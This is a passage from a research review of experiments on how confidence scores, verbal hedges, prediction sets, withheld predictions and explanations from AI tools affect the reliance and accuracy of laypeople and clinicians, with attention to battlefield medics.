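Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, gave 50 people a short lesson on the signs of skin cancer and then showed them 15 photographs, three of melanomas and 12 of harmless moles. Participants judged whether each photograph showed a melanoma, saw the AI's answer, and answered again. The AI classified 12 of the 15 correctly. Each participant saw one of four displays, with about a dozen people per display: no confidence score, the model's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated figure expressed as a frequency. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, people with the frequency display read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

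Participants who saw the frequency display were the only ones who switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident. Calibrating the percentage had no detectable benefit, though calibration changed it by only 8 points on average. The last number in the frequency display is roughly the square of the confidence, so a drop in confidence from 90% to 72% appears as a drop from 81 to 51. This larger drop, rather than the frequency format, may account for some of the display's effect on switching.

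No display helped people reject wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and participants had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 8 of 18 cases with no score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. Across the four groups, participants switched in 53% of disagreements, both when the AI was right (154 of 289) and when it was wrong (46 of 86).

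One reason is that the AI was sometimes wrong with high confidence. It classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%. At first, 86% of participants correctly recognised it as cancer, but their average confidence was only 63%. A participant with that level of confidence who simply compared it with the AI's would have switched to the wrong answer. Even a score that is well calibrated on average allows some confident mistakes, and these do the most harm when people are right but unsure.

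The advice raised participants' accuracy from 53% to 67%, still below the AI's 80%. All of the improvement came from a drop in false alarms from 321 to 215, while missed cancers rose from 32 to 34. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is with bleeding, the advice was less valuable than the gain in accuracy suggests.

The frequency display also kept participants from becoming more confident when they and the AI had agreed on a wrong answer. Their confidence fell by 2.5 points out of 100 with the frequency but rose by 13 points when no score was shown. The answers were still wrong, but people who are less sure have more reason to check them.

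### Confidence that is too high or too low

Cao and colleagues had so few people per display that they could easily have missed an effect of percentages. A larger experiment, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found a strong effect. In it, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

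| Average stated confidence | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction therefore reduced the benefit by at least 40%. People followed more wrong advice when the AI's confidence was too high and rejected more right advice when it was too low. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of the first group and 26% of the third answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

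In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants which kind of AI they had and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than in the first experiment, but they also rejected more correct advice, so their gain in accuracy hardly changed (8.0 points). They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were just as accurate. Labelling a tool as overconfident may thus make people use it less without helping them use it better.

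Medics probably also find miscalibration hard to notice, because the difficulty is partly statistical. An algorithm that is right 70% of the time rather than 80% makes only about one more error in every ten cases. It takes around 60 cases with known outcomes to distinguish a 10-point gap clearly from chance (two standard errors), and medics often don't learn the outcome.

There is some evidence against always showing the calibrated number. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which overconfident suggestions, adjusted to a model of how users behave, led to more accurate final answers than calibrated ones did. This makes sense if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But overconfident suggestions would mislead people who already follow advice too readily, and it is hard to design a display that distinguishes between the two groups. Li and colleagues also worry that adjusting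 confidence to influence users could manipulate them into choices that harm them.

### Words of doubt

Words can express uncertainty without a number. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory. Participants could search the internet, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot generated these answers in July 2023, and the researchers selected questions so that exactly half of the answers were wrong. The software's age matters little because the experiment measured how people reacted to a fixed error rate.

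One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The table gives the percentage of questions participants answered correctly.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
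|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages of the other two.)

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy compared with plain answers. General hedges did not, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges are better. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw either kind of hedge still did far worse than those without AI.

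The two hedges seem to have worked differently. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the general group were right 33% of the time, the same as those who saw only plain answers. People in the first-person group were right 44% of the time. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made them more suspicious of all the answers. They were also more likely to blame the AI's limits (21% against 7%), while the general group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The wording may therefore suggest one of the two sources of uncertainty, whether or not the makers intend it.

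In the general group, hedging raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the answer was right. At those rates, hedging an answer helps only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. If an algorithm is right 80% or 90% of the time, its hedges would have to be concentrated on its wrong answers to improve accuracy overall.

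Part of the benefit also came from participants checking the answers. Those in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Those in the general group spent 23 seconds longer on hedged answers. A medic can't search the internet to find out whether a casualty is bleeding, so the hedge would help only if it prompted another examination and there was time for one.

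Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". Few designers would expect a 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". The exact gap is uncertain, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Still, designers who want to replace a figure such as 70% with words should test the particular words they plan to use.

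### Lists of possible answers

Prediction sets have produced some of the better results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 participants in its main experiment. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences, choosing from 10 to 20 possible answers with no time limit. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a prediction set whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

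People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given the fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given the fixed list. The improvement was greatest when the set contained only one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets (2.8 answers on average instead of 2.5), accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets made people clearly faster on only one of the three tasks.

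The model alone was still more accurate than people with prediction sets on two of the tasks. It identified the emotion correctly 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than they did. One reason may be that the screen did not show which answer in a set the model rated most likely, so participants had to choose among two or three answers without its ranking. The trial therefore shows that a list of varying length is better than a fixed list, but not that it is better than one answer with a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* noted in 2025 that it was still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

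These results are more relevant to a medic looking for the cause of shock than to one deciding whether a casualty is bleeding, since a list containing both "yes" and "no" rules nothing out. Cresswell and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after every trial, so people could learn how far to trust the lists. Participants chose an answer from the list about as often as its stated accuracy warranted (on the emotion task, both figures were 92%), but medics would get little of this feedback.

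Designers must also decide whether users may choose an answer outside the prediction set, the list of answers the system offers. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 labels to pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the prediction set, while others could also choose "Other" and give a different answer. The restricted group was more accurate at every useful setting of the system, because people with a free choice have to recognize when the set leaves out the correct answer, and these participants were not good at that.

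Higher average accuracy can hide new mistakes, however. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) points out that requiring people to choose from a list can make them fail on cases they would have got right alone. It offers a method that caps how often this happens, though in data from two experiments with people, a lower cap reduced accuracy somewhat. If a medic notices that one side of a casualty's chest isn't moving but "collapsed lung" is missing from the list, a screen that accepts only listed answers would turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. This is a strong reason to give trained users an "Other" option, even though having one lowered lay users' accuracy.

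### Dots instead of a range

A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as a fixed number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. If a display uses 20 dots to forecast a casualty's blood pressure in half an hour, each dot represents a 5% chance. Three dots below 90 mmHg then mean a 15% chance that the pressure will be below 90. The medic can find this chance by counting dots, which a prediction interval doesn't allow.

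Dotplots may take time to read, though. Kim and colleagues summarise a house-valuation experiment by Prabhudesai and others (2023) in which dotplots forced people to slow down and think more analytically. That is welcome when pricing a house, but a medic with three casualties may not have the time. The experiment also gives little idea of how well people read dotplots at a glance.

### One score or many

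A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much less certain than others, so a single uncertainty score may hide a weak one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in finer detail helps. Following Kim and colleagues' design, they gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. A quarter saw no information about uncertainty. The rest saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

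None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% with no uncertainty shown and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. The displays did change behaviour:

- **Whole answer:** participants became slightly less confident in their own answers, and agreed with the AI about as often as before.
- **Reasoning steps:** participants lost more confidence in their own answers and checked less. They followed links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%.
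- **Words:** participants agreed with the AI more often, in 73% of cases instead of 67%.

More detail thus made people less careful. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram of reasoning steps was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it without looking elsewhere. This is safe only if the confidence scores are good, and language models often give high confidence to wrong answers. The researchers deliberately kept such cases in the study. Another weakness is that the word shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true.

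Each level of detail used a different method of calculating uncertainty and a different graphic (a bar, a diagram or a heat map), so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from that of design. Still, it gives developers a reason to be cautious about breaking a bleeding prediction into separate scores for heart rate, blood pressure and so on, because a medic might mistake those scores for an independent check on the prediction.

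### From volunteers to clinicians

Laypeople can start out relying too much on AI advice, and clinicians too little. The volunteers whom Cao and colleagues tested deferred to the AI in about half of their disagreements with it. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment mostly kept their own answers whatever the advice, so a warning that helps volunteers by reducing their reliance could make such clinicians less accurate. Experiments with laypeople can show that a display changes reliance, but not whether clinicians need a change in the same direction.

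Clinicians also know more than lay participants, and their knowledge may cover the cases where the algorithm is weak. Confidence scores did not improve the accuracy of volunteers guessing incomes, but those volunteers had almost no information to add to the model's, so the scores could still help a medic who can examine the casualty. Prediction sets succeeded with everyday objects, but this is weak evidence that they would help with a choice between diagnoses, where an expert may already have narrowed the options.

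The volunteers also risked only a few cents, and Li and colleagues expect that people may be more conservative in medical or military decisions. Cao's volunteers were already cautious, since they initially called 59% of the images cancer when only 20% were. A trained medic might choose a threshold more deliberately, or follow a protocol that sets one, so the same displayed percentage could lead to a different action.

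Finally, in most of these experiments the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, and most sessions lasted half an hour or less, so volunteers saw many errors while they were still paying attention. Clinicians who have used a mostly reliable tool for months may hardly look at its confidence score by the time it makes a serious mistake, and a half-hour experiment with newcomers cannot measure that.

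## Clinician trials of confidence scores and withheld predictions

Few researchers have tested confidence displays on clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI advice more or less useful to health professionals. Of these, 34 examined the clinician's expertise and 19 examined explanations, but only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. The true number is probably higher, because the review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants and its search ended on 1 May 2025. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time.

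### A certainty index for heart attacks

*SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues), an online survey from spring 2019, showed 36 heart tracings (ECGs) to 91 clinicians, the largest group of whom were ambulance staff. Every tracing came with the same story of a sweaty 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. The clinicians had to decide whether it showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most tracings also carried a "computer certainty index for a STEMI", which the researchers had made up and set at low (0% to 20%), medium (30% to 60%) or high (80% to 100%).

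The paper concludes that the index made clinicians more accurate, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this in their review. The paper's own counts show the opposite. Clinicians were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with an index (73.7%) and in 574 of 727 without one (79.0%). The paper also gives odds ratios for each level of the index, which can be converted into percentages:

| Index shown | Correct readings |
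|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low | 81% |
| Medium | 75% |
| High | 65% |

These percentages give the same total of 1,868 correct readings, so the mistake seems to be in the headline result, not the counts. Only the drop with a high index was clearly statistically significant.

Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low index creates doubt, which makes people look harder at the tracing. Despite its name, the index is a predicted probability, so 5% means high confidence that the tracing does not show a STEMI. A simpler explanation for the results is that two-thirds of the tracings did not show a STEMI. If the researchers spread the index levels evenly across the tracings, two-thirds of those with a high index did not show a STEMI, and clinicians who believed the index misread them.

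That would be over-reliance, but the study can't establish it. Knoery and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they compared correct with incorrect indices directly. Judging from the counts, only about eight tracings had no index and nine or ten had each level, so a few hard tracings in one group could have produced the whole pattern.

The other study in the review, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), tested 220 physicians on chest X-rays with high- or low-confidence AI advice. According to Jackson and colleagues, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's confidence was low. This suggests that a low score can affect the two groups differently, but it doesn't show whether either would have done better without it.

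### Pharmacists with and without a histogram

In the most detailed trial of a confidence display, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, then accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice, in random order. For 15 of them, the advice was a set of checkboxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the 50 prediction probabilities that the model produced for each image, which showed how much they varied.

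The model's real accuracy was 98.46%, but the researchers chose images that lowered it to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. In three of the cases where the model misidentified the pill, it still correctly advised rejecting the bottle, so its advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles.

The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures for decisions made without AI are averages for all wrongly filled or all correctly filled bottles.

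| AI advice | Bottles | No AI | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly reject a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rightly accept a correct drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly accept a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly reject a correct drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The paper concludes that the histogram safeguarded against advice to accept a wrong drug, the most dangerous error here. This conclusion rests on the third row, and each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. Each group had 15 pharmacists and so made 30 of these decisions. The group with the histogram got 25 right, and the group without it got 23 right. Pharmacists working alone caught 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles, equivalent to about 24 out of 30. The trial measured reliance on this kind of wrong advice far too few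 times to show whether the histogram reduced it.

The evidence is better on wrong advice to reject a correct drug, because each group made 240 such decisions. Pharmacists with the histogram resisted the advice in about 207 of them, and those with only checkboxes did so in about 195. The histogram may have helped a little, but both groups did worse than pharmacists working alone.

Lester and colleagues think the histogram created doubt, which made pharmacists more inclined to reject bottles whatever the AI advised. This explanation fits the first three rows but not the fourth, where the histogram group rejected fewer bottles than the checkbox group.

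Whether the histogram was worth having depends on the relative harm of the two errors. For every 100 bottles in the experiment, the averages work out as follows:

| | Wrong drugs accepted | Correct drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Checkboxes | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Checkboxes and histogram | 1.2 | 5.7 |

The checkboxes gave the highest overall accuracy, but the histogram does less total harm if accepting a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, which is surely true of many medicines. However, 24% of the bottles in the experiment were wrongly filled, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If people behaved the same way at that rate, the histogram would do less harm only if accepting a wrong drug were more than about 40 times as bad. A display that does less harm than another in an experiment with many errors can therefore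 do more harm in ordinary use, even if people respond to it in the same way.

The histogram group was also faster than the checkbox group, although it had more to look at. When the AI's advice to reject was correct, the histogram group took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the checkbox group. When it was wrong, the times were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. The histogram group was also faster than pharmacists without AI, except when the advice to reject was wrong, while the checkbox group was never faster than pharmacists without AI.

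This suggests that uncertainty displays may not slow people down, but the two groups were made up of different people. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and only one of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. With 15 people in each group, age or individual habits could account for a difference of a second or two.

A pharmacist can check this kind of advice by looking at two pictures again, but a medic can't check for a torn spleen that way, so the medic's doubts about the algorithm's answer are harder to resolve in a few seconds.

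### "The model defers to you"

Abstention should protect clinicians from wrong advice by withholding it. Researchers who estimate its benefits often assume that clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would if the algorithm did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

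The clinicians read the records of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they rated the likelihood that each of three conditions was a cause (heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) and chose which to treat. Some patients had several of these conditions and others had none.

1. Every clinician judged three patients without AI.
2. They then judged six more with AI, which gave a score from 0 to 100 for each condition.
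3. For 125 clinicians, the screen showed every score.
4. For the other 134, it replaced the bad ones with the message "the model defers to you".

The researchers chose by hand which predictions to withhold. Of the model's 135 predictions, they picked 28 that were right only 10% of the time on average and left the other 107, which were right 91% of the time. No real abstention method sorts predictions this well, so the test was close to a best case. The results below cover only the judgements to which those 28 predictions applied.

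| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

This trial did measure reliance on wrong advice and found a good deal of it. Showing the bad predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding them recovered most of that loss. Judged by accuracy alone, the assumption Jabbour and colleagues tested looks roughly correct.

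The kinds of mistakes changed, however. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% when they had no AI. The paper reports this as an 18% relative increase in missed diagnoses, which was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was significant. The change did not show in overall accuracy because clinicians also diagnosed fewer conditions that weren't there.

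If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, as in the earlier triage example, the rates in the table imply that withholding a bad prediction does less harm than showing it unless more than about 55% of the patients have the condition. But withholding it does more harm than having no AI once about 9% of them have the condition. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on the rise in missed diagnoses being real. If the rise is real, withholding bad predictions is a sensible way to limit the damage from a model that a unit already uses, but it would still leave some patients worse off than if the unit had no model.

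A weakness is that clinicians always judged the cases without AI before those with AI, so fatigue or a change in attention could explain part of the difference between the two sets of cases. Neither can explain the difference between the two groups with AI, because both groups saw the AI cases at the same stage.

### Why clinicians may read silence as "nothing wrong"

The clinicians in the deferral group had no obvious reason to misunderstand the message, because they had to answer a question about its meaning correctly before they could see it. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that the clinician should make their own assessment. People can know this and still interpret the message differently when they see it on a screen.

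Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations for the 35% rise in missed treatments. Clinicians may take a missing prediction as a sign that the condition is absent. The displayed scores may draw attention to the other conditions, so that a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia stops thinking about heart failure. The message may also make the case seem harder and push clinicians towards slow, analytical reasoning, which some research has linked to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain the rise.

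The first two explanations have different consequences for a medic. If other scores distract people from the missing one, the problem should mainly affect tools that cover several conditions. Such a tool might show low scores for a collapsed lung and a heart injury but withhold the score for bleeding. APPRAISE-HRI predicts only haemorrhage, so it has no other score to distract the medic. Jabbour and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment on a yes-or-no task, spotting animals in wildlife photographs, deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. But if people take a withheld score as reassurance, a tool with a single prediction has the same problem.

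Neither explanation has direct support yet. The trial did not ask clinicians what they thought the silence meant about the patient or compare different messages. But it does make Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis, that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, more plausible.

Misreading a withheld prediction could be worse for a bleeding casualty than it was in the trial. Jabbour and colleagues withheld predictions, for patients with and without the condition, because the predictions were wrong. A field tool would often withhold one because its signal was poor. Blood loss can cause cold fingers and a faint pulse, which may make the sensor fail. In that case, the missing prediction is itself a reason to worry, and even a medic who reads it as neutral would underestimate the risk.

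Designers could try to prevent this by adding an instruction. "No prediction: check for bleeding" gives the medic a next step and a reminder of the condition, whereas "the model defers to you" does neither clearly. Designers could also state why the prediction was withheld, since a medic can warm a hand or move a sensor but can do nothing about a lack of similar patients in the training data. Both ideas are reasonable, but they need the same kind of trial, with missed treatments as the main outcome.

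### Confidence levels in breast cancer diagnosis

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, looked at mental effort as well as accuracy. They asked 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right about 81% of the time. Participants worked through five stages of ten images each:

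1. no AI
2. the AI's answer
3. the answer with a probability for each of the three classes
4. the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked

The researchers counted a score as high if the model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%, and as low otherwise. As one would hope, low scores led clinicians to trust the AI slightly less (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agree with it slightly less (by 0.19 points) and take longer than they did at the stage that showed only an answer. High scores had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust.

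The abstract also reports that high scores led to over-reliance and lower accuracy, but this finding is doubtful. The results table gives a significant drop in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high scores and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points with low scores. For both p-values to be correct, the estimate for low scores would have to be about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores. For trust, agreement and time, the two estimates are about equally precise. The same would be true for accuracy if its two p-values were swapped in the table.

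The significant result would then be the 8.7-point drop with low scores. Image difficulty could explain this drop, since a model tends to give low scores to difficult images and is wrong about them more often. The drop would not be evidence for or against over-reliance on confident answers.

Rezaeian and colleagues inferred over-reliance from the drop in accuracy, but their trial did not measure reliance on wrong advice, and they did not report separately what clinicians did when the AI was wrong. To show over-reliance, they would have needed to count how often clinicians agreed with incorrect answers at each level of confidence.

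The results on mental effort are also tentative. No display significantly changed how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. Reported stress rose in all three stages that showed probabilities, but the rise was significant only when the screen first marked the tumour's location (0.39 points on a five-point scale). It was smaller in the last stage, which showed the most information. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so the effect of a display can't be separated from practice or tiredness. The participants were also at their own computers with no patient waiting, so the 0.39-point rise is a poor guide to how much stress the same screen would cause a medic already under strain.

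Other clinician studies have found even weaker effects on trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when the AI displayed high confidence and 6.96 when it displayed low confidence. Trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. *Clinician Perspectives on Trust and Adoption of AI* (2026), another breast cancer study from the same institute as Rezaeian's, found that adding features to explain the AI's output did not significantly increase trust or performance.

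If clinicians judge the AI mainly by whether it agrees with them, a confidence score will have the least effect when they and the AI make the same mistake, which is when it could help most. They will trust the AI's answer even if the screen marks it as doubtful.

### Maps of where the algorithm may be wrong

A display can show where a model's reading of a medical image is uncertain. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine (*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*). The model analyses each scan repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of its network. A coloured map over the scan shows high uncertainty where the results disagree.

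Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half with the map and half with only the AI's outline. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most, by 0.9 points, among the three residents, the least experienced group.

These changes may not be benefits, although Duan and colleagues count them as such. A third of the scans came from the group with the poorest outlines. A good warning should lower trust in those outlines and raise it in the others, but Duan and colleagues do not report trust separately for good and bad outlines. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher with the map (3.7 compared with 3.4), although adding a map doesn't improve an outline. The map may have saved time by helping them go straight to the doubtful areas, or by making the AI look more thorough, so that they checked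 less.

Five of the scans had obviously bad outlines, and the map highlighted the wrong areas in four of them. The paper does not report whether the physicians noticed the errors or would have corrected them, so these scans tested only the map, and the trial did not measure reliance on wrong advice.

The paper proposes that outlines with low overall uncertainty could proceed to automatic measurement and surgical planning, while the others would need a senior doctor's approval. In tests on 50 patients from other hospitals, about one in ten of the outlines below the uncertainty cut-off was unreliable. A physician who had learned to trust the map would have little reason to look for the unreliable ones.

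A map like this has no direct equivalent for a casualty's vital signs, because there is no image to colour. The closest option would be to shade the parts of a pulse waveform where the algorithm was uncertain. The trial gives some reason to think clinicians would welcome this, but no reason to think it would help them catch a wrong reading.

### Whether the warning appears when clinicians need it

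Even an ideal display can't help if the algorithm is highly confident when it misleads people. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) offers some evidence from examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When wrong AI guidance led examiners to change their decisions for the worse, the AI's output was unstable in 45.8% of cases. The examiners were also less confident in those decisions. A warning based on instability could therefore have appeared in nearly half of the harmful cases, but in the rest the AI's output was stable and wrong. The study did not test whether examiners would have heeded such a warning.

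In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed children correctly 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence in their decisions did not follow the AI's accuracy. The developers plan to add cues about the model's certainty to the next version but have not yet tested them.

### From prepared cases to casualties

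Participants in these trials had complete records or clear images and no time limit. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial typically spent about 20 minutes on nine patients, whose examination findings, blood tests and chest X-rays were already on the screen. They still had plenty of other information to use when they were told that the model had deferred. A medic whose model defers may have only a pulse, a blood pressure and the findings of a quick examination.

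Training may also affect how clinicians respond to wrong and withheld predictions. Jabbour and colleagues compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter. The bad predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy from 65% to 59% among physicians and from 72% to 51% in the other group. Withholding the predictions brought the second group back up to 66%. The study was too small to test these differences properly, but medics usually have less medical training than either group, so wrong predictions may reduce their accuracy more and withholding those predictions may help them more. However, missed diagnoses in the less-trained group rose from 32% without AI to 42% with the deferral message, so withholding predictions could help a medic overall and still lead them to miss more of the casualties who are bleeding.

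## Clinician trials of explanations and cited evidence

A low confidence score gives a clinician a reason to doubt an answer but no hint of what to check. An explanation might provide that hint. If a tablet shows that its high estimate of bleeding risk is based mainly on a systolic pressure of 60, but the casualty is pink and talking, the medic can check the blood pressure cuff. Trials with clinicians have rarely found this benefit, and many could not have detected it.

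### What each kind of explanation shows

Six kinds of explanation recur in the research. The table gives an invented example of each for a casualty whom an algorithm has classified as bleeding.

| Kind | What the medic might see | What could give a wrong answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that weighed most | "Main factor: systolic pressure 60" | A reading that doesn't fit the patient |
| Highlighted region | Colour over part of a scan or pulse waveform | Colour over something irrelevant |
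| Similar past cases | Four earlier casualties who were bleeding | This casualty doesn't resemble them |
| What would change the answer | "Low risk if heart rate were below 95" | A trivial change reverses the answer |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing for internal bleeding | A false statement or a gap in the argument |
| Cited sources | Passages from a trauma guideline | Passages that don't support the answer |

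Lists of inputs usually come from a method called SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP dominates their field. An early example is Prescience, a program that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, show its display for a patient whose odds of low oxygen in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the usual figure. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, other factors by 1.2 and a normal pulse by 0.75, which together give 2.4. An anaesthetist shown only the 2.4 would not learn from it that shallow breaths, which they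 can correct, were adding to the risk.

These figures describe how the model calculated its output, which may not reflect the cause of the patient's condition. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of heart-surgery models, warns that such explanations only approximate the model and can be unstable. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output, can be unstable too. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) reports that some are noisy and can change substantially after a tiny change to the image.

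Researchers have tested counterfactuals, which show what would change an algorithm's answer, less often on clinicians. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals above two kinds of heatmap for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Such ratings don't show whether anyone caught a mistake.

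### The test for a warning cue

Like any confidence display, an explanation can warn a clinician only if it looks different when the output is wrong. Suppose explanations look odd for 30% of an algorithm's wrong answers. If they also look odd for 30% of its right answers, a clinician who rejects every answer with an odd explanation will reject right and wrong answers at the same rate. If they look odd for only 5% of its right answers, odd explanations are six times as common among wrong answers, and the clinician has good reason to check when one appears. This sixfold difference is a likelihood ratio, like the earlier one for bleeding, but for the algorithm's mistakes.

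Some explanations are likely to fail this test because of how they work. A program that retrieves similar cases often picks only cases with the diagnosis the algorithm has already chosen. A language model that has to justify a diagnosis can usually produce some argument for it. Even a visible difference helps only if clinicians notice and understand it.

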